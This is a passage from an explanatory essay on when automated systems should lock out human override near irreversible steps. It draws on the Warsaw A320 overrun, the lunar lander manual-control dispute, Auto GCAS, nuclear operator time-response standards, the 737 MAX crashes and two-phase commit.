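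A lock is easiest to justify when the machine can reliably detect the dangerous state and the blocked command would be harmful whatever the person knew. Firing the thrusters while the docking probe still holds the ship is a clear case. An escape at two metres is less clear, because a crew with strong evidence of a fault might be right to choose it.

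## What if the automation is wrong after the cut-off?

Barring override near a critical step makes sense if a person is more likely to be wrong than the machine. But when the machine fails, the ban stops the only people who could correct it. The machine can fail even when every sensor is working.

### Nine seconds on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 carrying 70 people, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides the wheel brakes, the pilots had two ways to slow it down. *Ground spoilers* are panels that rise from the wings to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway. *Thrust reversers* redirect the engines' airflow forwards.

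Spoilers and thrust reversers can both be disastrous if they deploy in the air. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320's computers kept both devices locked until sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists the conditions. The spoilers would extend only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers needed weight on both legs. The crew could not override these conditions, even in an emergency.

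The crew had heard warnings of *wind shear*, a sudden change in the wind, and kept about 20 knots of extra speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. By then a storm front was passing, and a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit was pushing them along the runway.

The right leg touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway. The left leg followed nine seconds and about 755 metres later. During those nine seconds, the pilot pressed the brake pedals and selected full reverse thrust, but neither had any effect. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after the left leg touched. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, began to work about two seconds after that. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. The training captain and a passenger died.

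A rough calculation suggests that the overrun would not have been fatal without the lock's nine-second delay. The aircraft was moving at 87 metres per second when the right leg touched. Suppose the spoilers and reversers had started to deploy at that moment and had taken three seconds to work, and the aircraft had then slowed at 2.1 metres per second squared, its average in the accident. It would have stopped about 50 metres past the end of the runway, short of the embankment. Water under the tyres makes this estimate uncertain.

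The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. It found that abandoning the landing was justified and still possible, but the bump from the right leg had given the crew the false impression that both legs were down, and they kept trying to brake as the runway ran out.

The sensors correctly detected too little weight on the left leg, but the designers' definition of "landed" did not cover an aircraft rolling on one leg. The pilots could have bypassed the condition on the wheel brakes by turning off the anti-skid system. That system stops the wheels from locking, though, so turning it off on a flooded runway would have been a poor choice.

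The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency way to use spoilers and reversers whether or not the aircraft met the conditions. It also recommended that Lufthansa state in its manual how much more runway pilots need when they land with extra speed. On later A320s, the spoilers rise partway once the pilot has selected reverse thrust and one leg is carrying weight. The loss of lift pushes the other leg down, and the spoilers then extend fully. This change would have helped in Warsaw without giving pilots an override. The spoilers still can't deploy this way in flight, because neither leg is carrying weight.

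### The dispute over the lunar lander

NASA and SpaceX are arguing about a similar choice for the version of the Starship rocket that SpaceX is building to land astronauts on the Moon, which no one has flown yet. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general, the agency's independent auditor, reported that they disagree about whether the lander meets NASA's requirement for manual control.

The crew must be able to take manual control in every phase of flight, according to the passages quoted in The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*. NASA OIG's summary, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, describes the disputed part as the crew's ability to override automated systems during descent. An audit excerpt on the news site ArcaMax describes the disagreement as being about the requirement's "intent". This wording suggests that SpaceX thinks its design complies, not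 that it rejects the requirement. The published extracts do not give SpaceX's technical reasons.

NASA and SpaceX's earlier disagreement over the Crew Dragon capsule is better documented. The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a blog post, quotes press coverage of it. SpaceX at first wanted only touchscreens, with few flight commands for the crew, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped arrange a compromise that let crews steer through the touchscreens.

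SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA had to give Crew Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement. The capsule still had some manual control, since its first crew steered it by hand in 2020. The inspector general pointed out that SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years before carrying astronauts. Starship will have no comparable record of landing on the Moon.

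NASA tracks manual control of the lander as a risk, and the inspector general found that this risk was getting worse. The lander was approaching its *critical design review*, when engineers settle the detailed design. The inspector general warned that if NASA and SpaceX had no concrete solution by then, automation might become the only way to land unless they changed the design late and risked further delay. The inspector general judged that this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for another waiver.

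A flight record can support a waiver only if it is long enough. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* counts 12 crewed Dragon missions since 2020. If each mission had a 22% chance of failing, all 12 would still succeed about one time in 20, so those flights alone are weak evidence of high reliability. Dragon's cargo flights add to that evidence, but the lander is required to make only one successful uncrewed landing before it carries people.

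According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, the limit for the chance of losing a crew during lunar operations is about 1 in 40. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is within this limit, from flights alone, would take 119 consecutive successful flights. NASA therefore has to rely mostly on analysis and simulation, which cover the failures that engineers have thought of. Manual control is most valuable for failures they haven't thought of.

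Crews need training to use manual controls. The Space Review also cites a 2025 warning from the US Government Accountability Office that delays could leave astronauts without enough time or equipment to train on the lander's controls. Poor training would weaken the case for manual control, because an unpractised crew is more likely to take over wrongly.

Slow software could weaken it too. In *NESC GN&C TDT Best Practices*, a NASA publication on piloted spacecraft, Osborn-Hoff, Dennehy and Null (2022) warn that the delay between a pilot's input and the thrusters' response seems to be growing as designers add layers of software. A US military standard for aircraft allows up to 0.10 seconds of delay for the best category of handling and 0.25 seconds for the worst acceptable one. Osborn-Hoff, who works for Blue Origin, SpaceX's rival in building lunar landers, expects powered landings to tolerate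 less delay than gentler tasks. He had only one historic vehicle, the Apollo lunar module, from which to derive requirements for such landings.

NASA has agreed to review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lander. It has also added a test flight in Earth orbit in 2027, before a first landing planned for 2028. On that flight, astronauts will practise meeting and docking with one or both landers, but they cannot practise a descent to the Moon. The space-industry site New Space Economy reports that the critical design review had moved to August 2026. In a May 2026 summary, the inspector general still described the disagreement as unresolved. Blue Origin had not yet made the main decisions about manual control on its own lander.

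### What the Apollo crews did by hand

The inspector general supports the requirement by pointing out that astronauts used backup manual controls on all six Apollo landings. "Backup" is misleading here, because the commanders took over in roughly the last 200 metres mainly to choose where to land, not because the automation had broken down each time.

On Apollo 11 in 1969, the computer was steering the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong took over about 150 metres above the surface, flew past the crater and landed more than two minutes later, with less than a minute of descent fuel left. He tilted the lander with a hand controller and adjusted its rate of descent with a switch, but the computer still turned those commands into thruster firings and engine power.

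Armstrong supplied information the computer lacked, because the lander had no sensor that could recognise boulders. A modern lander that can detect such hazards has less need of a person to spot them. Since no Apollo crew let the computer complete a landing, nobody knows how many automatic landings would have failed.

The Apollo takeovers happened close to the ground, but they still left time to act. Armstrong had two minutes, and he had been watching the descent at the controls after years of practice. His success is weak evidence that someone could take over from failed automation with five seconds left.

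Boeing's Starliner is a better example of people rescuing a spacecraft from a technical failure. When its thrusters failed near the space station in 2024, the capsule temporarily lost control before the crew and ground controllers regained it, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. They too had time, because the capsule could wait at its holding point.

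### A system that waits for the last moment

On some fighter aircraft, the pilot flies and the automation intervenes at the last moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It protects pilots who black out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate so closely on a target that they fail to notice the approaching ground.

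Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and then pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety clearance. The system intervenes only when the path is about to enter that clearance. It performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

In an invented example, an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 177 metres of height in the one second it needs to roll upright. It then pulls up along a curve of radius v²/a, where v is its speed and a is its net acceleration. If a is four times gravity, after allowing for gravity working against the pull, the radius is about 1,590 metres and the aircraft loses another 470 metres before it levels out. The system therefore has to act by the time the aircraft is about 640 metres above the clearance height, 3.6 seconds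 before it would reach that height.

A warning would have to come several seconds earlier to give the pilot time to take over. F-16 pilots often fly low or dive steeply on purpose, so many of those warnings would be false, and pilots might learn to ignore them or turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions.

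For the same reason, the pilot can cancel a recovery with the control stick or a switch on it. An unconscious pilot won't cancel it, and a conscious one may know something that isn't on the map. A disoriented pilot could still cancel a necessary recovery, and the designers accepted that risk.

The US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16s and their pilots. In 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived at full power while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Some of the pilots counted as saved might have avoided a crash without it, but this student had very little time left to regain consciousness.

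Auto GCAS can let the pilot override it because cancelling a false recovery restores normal flight. A crew that cancels a docking two metres from the port has no such safe state to return to. An override also works only if the pilot recognises the false recovery in time. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that an override can fail when its designers expect pilots to respond too quickly.

### Remedies for a faulty lock

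The simplest remedy is to give people an emergency switch that overrides the lock, as the Warsaw investigators suggested. But the switch also lets people make the mistakes that the lock was there to prevent. Designers have four other options, each of which addresses a different kind of failure.

One option is an *independent monitor*, a separate computer that checks a few quantities, such as speed and distance, and can only command an abort. The ATV's ABORT button used separate hardware and software, but a person had to press it. A monitor can react faster than a person, but it can also raise false alarms.

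The invented docking figures from the previous section show how good the monitor has to be. Suppose dangerous faults affect one approach in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of them.

| At 2 metres | Crashes in 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 90 |
| Monitor with one false abort in 10,000 approaches | about 65 |
| Monitor with one false abort in 1,000 approaches | about 92 |

A monitor that raises ten times as many false alarms is therefore slightly worse than none. At 20 metres, where aborting is much safer, either monitor would cut crashes to about nine. A monitor needs its own cut-off, though it can be later than a person's if the monitor raises false alarms less often.

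A *second sensor path* helps when the lock depends on a wrong measurement, but how much it helps depends on how the designer combines the sensors. In this example, each sensor is wrong one time in 1,000, whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground, and the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for unlocking the spoilers | Locked on the ground | Unlocked in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must show "ground" | about 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
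| Either sensor is enough | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 |
| Two of three sensors must show "ground" | about 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |

The A320's requirement for weight on both legs resembles the first rule. This is sensible if deployment in the air is the worse accident, but it makes a lock-out on the runway more likely. A third weight sensor would not have helped in Warsaw, because the left leg really was too lightly loaded, but the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could have. The flight recorder shows that it never read more than two feet during the nine seconds.

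Radio altimeters also fail. In 2009, a faulty one on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam showed that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle in flight, and nine people died in the crash. A designer who adds a new kind of sensor should therefore require a second signal to agree with it, such as weight on at least one leg, before it can release the spoilers.

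A third option is to *keep an abort available after steering is no longer allowed*. ArduPilot's *How to Abort an Autolanding* describes how open-source autopilot software for drones and other small craft separates aborting from steering. The operator can abort the landing by sending a command or briefly pushing the throttle above 90%, and the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft. The operator has to fly it only after separately switching to a manual mode. An operator who sees a dog on the runway can therefore stop the landing even if they can't fly the aircraft themselves.

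An abort works only while the machine has somewhere safe to go. Near the end of an Apollo descent, a lander that was too low and falling too fast could have hit the surface before its upper stage climbed away. An abort also needs working equipment. Apollo's upper stage had its own engine, but Starship is meant to land and take off again as a single vehicle, so an engine failure that prevents a safe landing could also prevent an escape.

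The last option is to *move the cut-off earlier and require a hold before it*. During the hold, people can check the vehicle without hurrying and give up control only once they are satisfied. Dragon already pauses 20 metres from the station. But a check finds only faults that have already appeared. If faults were equally likely at every moment of a 30-minute approach, a hold just before the last four minutes would miss the 13% that appear after it. Moving the cut-off to that hold would also bar the crew from taking control for about four minutes instead of half a minute.

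A hold suits docking because a capsule can easily wait, and it would work well with a monitor that takes over the crew's watch after their cut-off. An aircraft on a runway can't wait, so it needs better sensor logic and a way to abandon the landing. A lunar lander can hover only while its fuel lasts. Its crew would benefit most from an abort that stays available as long as escape is possible, and from getting enough manual control early enough in the descent to choose another landing site.

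## How are the limits set from test data?

UN Regulation No. 157 gives no reason for its ten-second wait, and SpaceX's broadcasts give none for the two-metre hands-off point. The American nuclear industry has left a clearer record of how it set its limits. Its engineers drafted a rule for how much time a plant's operators must have, researchers tested the draft on working operators, and committees have since revised the rule.

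The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) helps a designer decide whether operators may carry out a safety action, such as starting a cooling pump, or whether the plant must do it automatically. A safety analysis may count on an operator action only if the action passes certain time tests, and an action that passes is called a credited operator action. The standard began as a draft called N660 and became ANSI/ANS-58.8 in 1984, with new editions in 1994 and 2019.

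### Subtracting the delays

In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) explain how the draft worked. The designer starts with the time between a fault and the moment when the plant would exceed one of its design limits. The designer then subtracts the time before the first alarm, when the operators don't yet know that anything is wrong, and the time the equipment and the plant need to respond once somebody has acted, because a pump has to start and its water has to take effect. The operators have whatever is left. This is another form of the lead-time inequality, with the machine's delays subtracted first.

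The remaining time has to cover two periods. *Time Test 1* is a period after the alarm in which the designer may not rely on the operators to act. The operators can use it to get over the surprise, check that the automatic systems have worked, diagnose the fault and plan a response. *Time Test 2* is the time for the action. It is a fixed allowance plus, in the draft, at least 45 seconds for the operator to use each necessary switch or control and check that it has worked.

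If too little time remains for both tests, the designer has to automate the action or redesign the system so that the limit arrives later.

Both tests are longer for rarer events. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the minimum times in the 1994 edition, where n is the number of controls the operator has to use. The last column gives the total time for an action with two controls.

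| Type of event | Expected frequency at one reactor | Time Test 1 | Time Test 2 | Total for two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 8 min |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 15 min |
| Limiting fault | Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 27 min |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant would exceed a design limit 20 minutes after a fault. The alarm sounds after 1 minute and the cooling system needs 4 minutes to take effect, so the operators have 15 minutes to complete an action that uses two controls. If the fault is moderately frequent, the designer can leave the action to them with 7 minutes to spare. If it is infrequent, they have exactly enough time. If it is a limiting fault, the designer must automate the action, even though the plant would behave the same way in all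 three cases.

The drafters gave operators more time in rare events because these are usually the most dangerous. They expected operators to be under more stress and less familiar with what to do. This is plausible, but an experiment can check it.

### Ten faults and 24 crews

The drafters had hardly any data when they chose their times. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, recall that an early search found few response times from real plant emergencies. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), therefore turned to operator training simulators, which are full-size copies of a control room connected to a computer that imitates the plant.

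Beare and colleagues used one for tests on a boiling-water reactor, in which steam from the reactor drives the turbine directly. Twenty-four crews from three utilities took part during their regular refresher training. Each crew had four or five members, nearly all of them licensed operators, and faced up to ten faults without knowing which would come next. A computer checked the position of every switch four times a second.

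The researchers measured the time from the first sign of a fault, usually an alarm, to the first significant action by anyone in the crew. They then compared the 95th percentile of these times with the draft's first test, as the drafters had recommended.

| Fault | Median | 95th percentile | Draft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control failure | 12 s | 69 s | 300 s |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 s | 57 s | 300 s |
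| Feedwater pump failure | 10 s | 55 s | 300 s |
| Turbine shutdown | 17 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Leaking condenser tube | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 112 s | 297 s | 300 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |
| Loss of outside power | 12 s | 55 s | 600 s |
| Relief valve stuck open | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Damaged fuel | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |

Two of the ten faults exceeded the draft limit, but both results need qualification. None of the 21 crews with a recorded time for the leaking tube took more than 300 seconds, and the slowest took 299. The figure of 322 seconds comes from a lognormal curve that the researchers fitted to these times. The curve may be right, because 21 crews are too few to show how long the slowest one in twenty would take.

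When the condenser lost its vacuum, four of 19 crews took more than five minutes, and the slowest took 385 seconds. The researchers started the clock when the fault began, because all but one of the crews acted before the alarm sounded. Until the alarm, the clearest sign was a slowly falling reading on the generator's output meter. The 385 seconds therefore includes detection time, which the draft's first test does not count. A fault without obvious early signs can develop for several minutes before anyone has a reason to respond.

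The results fit less well with the idea that rarer events need more time. Crews responded fastest to damaged fuel, the only limiting fault in the series. The draft allowed 20 minutes for it, but the 95th percentile response time was 22 seconds.

Beare and colleagues suggest that the nature of the task matters more than the category of the event. Damaged fuel triggers an unmistakable alarm and requires a simple, well-rehearsed response. When a relief valve sticks open, someone has to walk to a panel behind the main controls and read a temperature recorder to identify the valve. Rare events can also be familiar, because operators train repeatedly for the worst accidents, including a major loss of cooling water, which none of them had seen at a working plant.

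The experiment included only one limiting fault and two infrequent events, too few to determine the right limits for those categories. It also could not test the effect of fear, because the crews knew that no one would get hurt. In a real accident, fear might slow them down in the way the drafters expected.

### Simulators and real plants

The crews in the simulator had other advantages. Two or three operators normally ran a reactor of this kind, but these crews had at least four members, and timing stopped as soon as any one of them acted. If each member has a 50% chance of being faster than the typical operator, the chance that at least one of four will be faster is 94%. The crews also expected something to go wrong. Eight of them dealt with the feedwater control failure before its alarm sounded, and Beare and colleagues doubted that this would happen as often in an ordinary shift.

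The Oak Ridge programme had planned for this problem by also collecting response times from real incidents. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) reports that experienced operators were generally faster in the simulator and that their times varied less. In real plants, operators took much longer to respond to faults that developed gradually than to sudden ones, and their times were more spread out. The simulator did not reproduce that difference. The researchers think this is because real faults occur in a much wider variety of circumstances.

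Across all events, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, the 99th percentile is then almost ten times the median. A designer who measures a median of one minute in a real plant should therefore expect about one response in a hundred to take nearly ten minutes or longer.

### Fast crews still missed steps

Operators can act within a time limit and still do the wrong thing. Beare and colleagues also found that crews left out 33 of the 614 control operations (5.4%) that their written procedures specifically required. A standard handbook of human error estimated a rate of 0.3% for steps in a written procedure, although that figure covered all kinds of work, not just emergencies.

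The rate varied between the utilities. Crews from the utility whose control room the simulator copied missed 3.1% of the required operations. Crews from the second utility missed 10.4%. The third sent only three crews, who missed none. Many of the missed steps were minor housekeeping tasks, so these percentages don't measure the chance of an accident.

Crews tended to miss more steps during the faults they responded to fastest. The researchers suggest that operators may have relied on memory in those cases and consulted their procedures in the slower ones. But five of the six fastest crews missed no steps. A quick response was therefore a poor predictor of whether a crew would complete every step.

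*Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), the programme's final report, concludes that response time alone is an inadequate basis for deciding what to leave to operators. Operators can fail even when they have enough time, although too little may guarantee failure. The report proposes a computer model that would predict how likely a crew is to complete every required action correctly by a given time, allowing for the time needed to notice and correct mistakes. A designer could then require a particular level of reliability instead of a fixed number of minutes.

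The model was not ready for that use. It treated the whole plant as a simple time delay and did not represent how operators work as a crew. Its predictions agreed reasonably well with records of real relief-valve failures, but Kozinsky and colleagues wanted a thorough test before regulators relied on it.

Later experiments measured performance in more detail. Krois and Haas describe scoring whether operators started each task, how many of its steps they performed correctly and whether they achieved its purpose. The researchers also recorded how long important quantities, such as the water level in a steam generator, stayed outside their proper range. A crew could respond within seconds and still get a poor score because the plant took too long to recover.

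### What later data changed

By 1991, the committee responsible for the standard was comparing its time tests with newer industry data, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. In *Use of simulator data on operator response times to support revision*, Moieni, Spurgin and Spurgin (1992) analysed response times from an industry programme of simulator experiments and recommended changing the definitions of both time tests.

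The numbers changed little in the 1994 edition, as Lee and colleagues report it. The first test still allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes, as in the draft that Oak Ridge tested, and the time for each control rose from 45 seconds to one minute. The edition therefore kept the longer limits for rare events, even though the Oak Ridge experiments had found no sign that crews needed them. Those limits still have some justification as a precaution, since nobody had tested crews who believed they were in danger.

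NRC staff wanted to endorse the 1994 edition of the standard to close a safety question open since 1978. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety opposed this in 1995 because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The committee repeated its concern in NRC's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000).

According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency closed the question in 2000 without any new requirement because it judged that better training, staffing and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. It had earlier estimated that automating more actions would cost about 72 million dollars across 143 plants. For that estimate, it assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts early in an emergency, while automatic controls fail about once in 10,000.

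When no single time is binding, the limit can depend heavily on local practice. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in a pipe that drains water from the reactor's cooling system. Safety analyses for several South Korean plants assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes. Regulators accepted operator action after 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were based. The 1994 standard would require a minimum of 7 or 14 minutes for an action with one control, depending on how often the analyst expects the pipe to break. Differences between operators can't explain a range from 7 to 30 minutes for the same event.

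Assuming a longer time can also cause problems. Lee and colleagues argue that assuming 30 minutes can make the calculated consequences of an accident much worse than the real ones would be, which reduces the calculated safety margin. They want each plant to check whether the standard suits it before adopting the shorter times, and to make the instructions that accompany alarms clearer.

### Testing each action where it happens

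The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirement for each manual action that has a time limit. The society reaffirmed this edition in 2024. Earlier editions were mainly for designers, and the society described the times in the 1994 edition as minimum values that a plant's design had to provide, not as a basis for procedures or training. The 2019 edition also applies to working plants, which have to show that people can perform a particular action in time and keep that evidence up to date.

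A dispute at the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey shows why the evidence has to match the action. After a leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and operators must switch them to another supply before the tank runs dry. In 1996, the station changed its procedure, which gave operators less time to make the switch. It assumed they would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains why the agency rejected the station's justification.

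In the hardest case, a particular valve failed to close by itself and operators had to take extra steps. The station's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews whose times supported the change had completed an easier task in time, without ever performing those steps. The analysis also left out the time operators would lose making and correcting a mistake.

In such reviews, the NRC used the 1984 edition as guidance but allowed plants to propose other times if their analysis took human performance into account. Its reviewers looked at the route an operator would walk, the conditions along the way, the instruments that would reveal the problem, and the training and help available. They also applied the standard's rule that a plant may rely on operators only if a single mistake with one control would not make the plant exceed its design requirements.

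Testing each action can reveal local obstacles, such as a recorder on a back panel, that a general table of times would miss. But each test involves fewer people, since a single plant might have only half a dozen crews.

### A reaction time built into take-off

Aviation regulators have also turned measured reaction times into a limit. For every take-off, an airliner's crew calculate a decision speed, called V1. If they decide to stop, they must begin by the time the aircraft reaches V1. After that, they normally take off even if an engine has failed, because too little runway may be left to stop.

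The pilot's reaction time comes before V1. Under certification rules, an engine is assumed to fail slightly before V1, and the aircraft keeps gaining speed while the pilot recognises the failure and takes the first action to stop. Manufacturers measure this reaction time in flight tests, but guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sets a minimum of one second even if the test pilots were faster.

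Test pilots know in advance that they will abandon a take-off and airline pilots don't, so the rules add a margin to the required stopping distance. The margin is the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1, or about 154 metres at 150 knots.

A margin equal to two seconds of travel at a steady speed gives the pilot less than two extra seconds to decide, because the aircraft keeps accelerating until the pilot acts. Suppose it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and can slow down at 3 metres per second squared. If the pilot starts to stop one second after V1, the aircraft covers 78 metres in that second, and its stopping distance grows by 52 metres because it is going faster. That uses 130 metres of the 154-metre margin, which would be gone after about 1.2 seconds.

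Pilots have often abandoned take-offs too late. A training guide that the FAA and the aviation industry produced in the early 1990s examined 74 cases in which an airliner ran off the runway after its pilots abandoned a take-off. In more than half, the pilots had begun to stop above V1. Many of those aircraft could probably have taken off. Pilots now often take their hand off the thrust levers at V1, which makes it harder to stop by reflex.

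The take-off rule separates the measured time from the allowance for ordinary pilots, so if better data showed that airline pilots needed longer, regulators would know which part of the calculation to change. The early nuclear standard lacked this advantage because each of its limits (5, 10 and 20 minutes) combined reaction time, diagnosis and caution in a single number.

### Four seconds on the Boeing 737 MAX

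Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. On both flights, a single sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column and use a switch to reverse the tail's movement. If the tail kept moving, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut off power to the motor that moved it.

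According to a Boeing document uncovered in a US House of Representatives investigation, the typical reaction time was about 4 seconds, and a reaction slower than 10 seconds made the failure catastrophic. Boeing therefore knew that the outcome depended on the slowest reactions, but it based its assessment on a typical pilot. If pilots' reaction times followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 seconds and the same spread as in the earlier worked example, about 3% would exceed 10 seconds.

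The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found a further problem in September 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had made the tail move without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to deal with all of this at once and work out which problem was most urgent.

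Three crews faced this combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. They cut off power to the tail's motor after MCAS had activated several times, and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but never cut off the power. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut it off but could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying, and later turned the power on again.

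Measuring the first input would have missed most of this. Pilots in both accidents pulled back and used the switch to move the tail, much like the many drivers in takeover experiments who brake or steer within a few seconds. But the pilots did not understand why the nose kept dropping. As in the Salem tests, the evidence came from people performing an easier task than the one that mattered.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing repeat its safety assessments, accounting for every alert that a failure could produce, and that it check other airliners for the same weakness. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors specialists to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and then to add those methods to its rules and guidance.

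The quickest changes were to the aircraft. When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, the new software compared two sensors and did not activate if they disagreed. It could activate only once each time the nose rose too high, and it could no longer move the tail so far that pilots were unable to control the aircraft with the column. These changes made a slow response by pilots much less dangerous.

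In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened aircraft certification and told the FAA to review the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots. Two years later, Congress exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX from a deadline for installing a more modern alerting system, but required Boeing to add another source of data on the angle of the nose and a way to silence false stall warnings. The FAA revised its general safety assessment rules in 2024, mainly to deal with hidden failures that can combine with a second fault. None of these measures replaced the 4-second assumption with another single number for every failure. This is sensible because the time pilots need to respond depends on what else is happening in the cockpit.

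### How many people have to succeed?

Better tests would still leave the problem of numbers. Suppose 24 crews attempt an action and all 24 finish in time. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be fairly high if the test happened to include only crews who succeed. If each crew fails with probability p, and one crew's result does not affect another's, the probability that all n succeed is:

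> (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Even if all 24 crews succeed, the test can't rule out a failure rate as high as 11.7%, or more than one in nine.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A designer needs 299 trials without a failure to support a claim of 99% success, or 473 trials if one crew fails. A plant that tests its own six crews can find actions that are clearly too slow, but it can't show that an action is reliable.

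Exact times give more information than counts of successes. If the slowest of 24 crews takes two minutes and the limit is ten, the action is probably safer than if the slowest takes nine and a half. But to express this as a percentage, an analyst again has to assume a shape for the distribution, because there is a 29% chance that none of the 24 crews is slower than the true 95th percentile. Lognormal curves fitted the Oak Ridge times well, but a curve that fits the middle of a distribution may still be wrong for the slowest times.

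Repeating the test with the same crews does not fully solve the problem. Ten exercises with 24 crews test ten different actions, so they don't amount to 240 independent trials of one action. Giving each crew the same fault ten times would mostly measure practice. Beare and colleagues did find that a crew that was slow in one exercise was only slightly more likely to be slow in the next, which suggests that the fault mattered more than the crew. Even so, a designer can't use quick responses to damaged fuel as evidence about a slow loss of vacuum.

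Fifty plants with six crews each could supply 300 trials, just enough to support a claim of 99% success if no crew failed. The result would apply to every plant only if their alarms, procedures and training were nearly the same. Even in the Oak Ridge experiment, where every crew used the same simulator, one utility's operators missed required steps at more than three times the rate of another's.

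## How do software systems create time before an irreversible step?

Programmers can usually choose when a payment or a deletion becomes irreversible, unlike a reactor crew, whose time to act depends on how fast the plant heats up or loses water. Database designers have been making that choice since the 1970s, and banks, stock exchanges and cloud companies now use both waiting periods and cut-offs.

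### One transfer, two banks

Suppose a customer moves £100 from Bank A to Bank B. If Bank A deducts the money and Bank B's computer crashes before adding it, the £100 disappears. This example is simplified, since real banks usually exchange payment messages and settle up later. *Two-phase commit* is the standard way to ensure that either every database involved makes a change or none does. A program called the coordinator runs it in four steps.

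1. The coordinator asks both banks whether they can complete the transfer.
2. Bank A checks that the customer has £100 and locks the money so that nothing else can spend it. Bank B checks that the receiving account is open. Each bank saves to disk whatever it would need to finish the job after a crash, and then votes yes or no.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own disk. If either votes no, or fails to answer in time, it writes "abort".
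4. The coordinator sends the decision to both banks, which carry it out and release their locks.

The transfer becomes irreversible in step 3, once the word "commit" is safely on disk, although neither balance has changed yet. Each bank's own cut-off comes earlier, when it votes yes. It can back out of the transfer for any reason before that vote, but not on its own afterwards, because the coordinator may already have relied on the vote.

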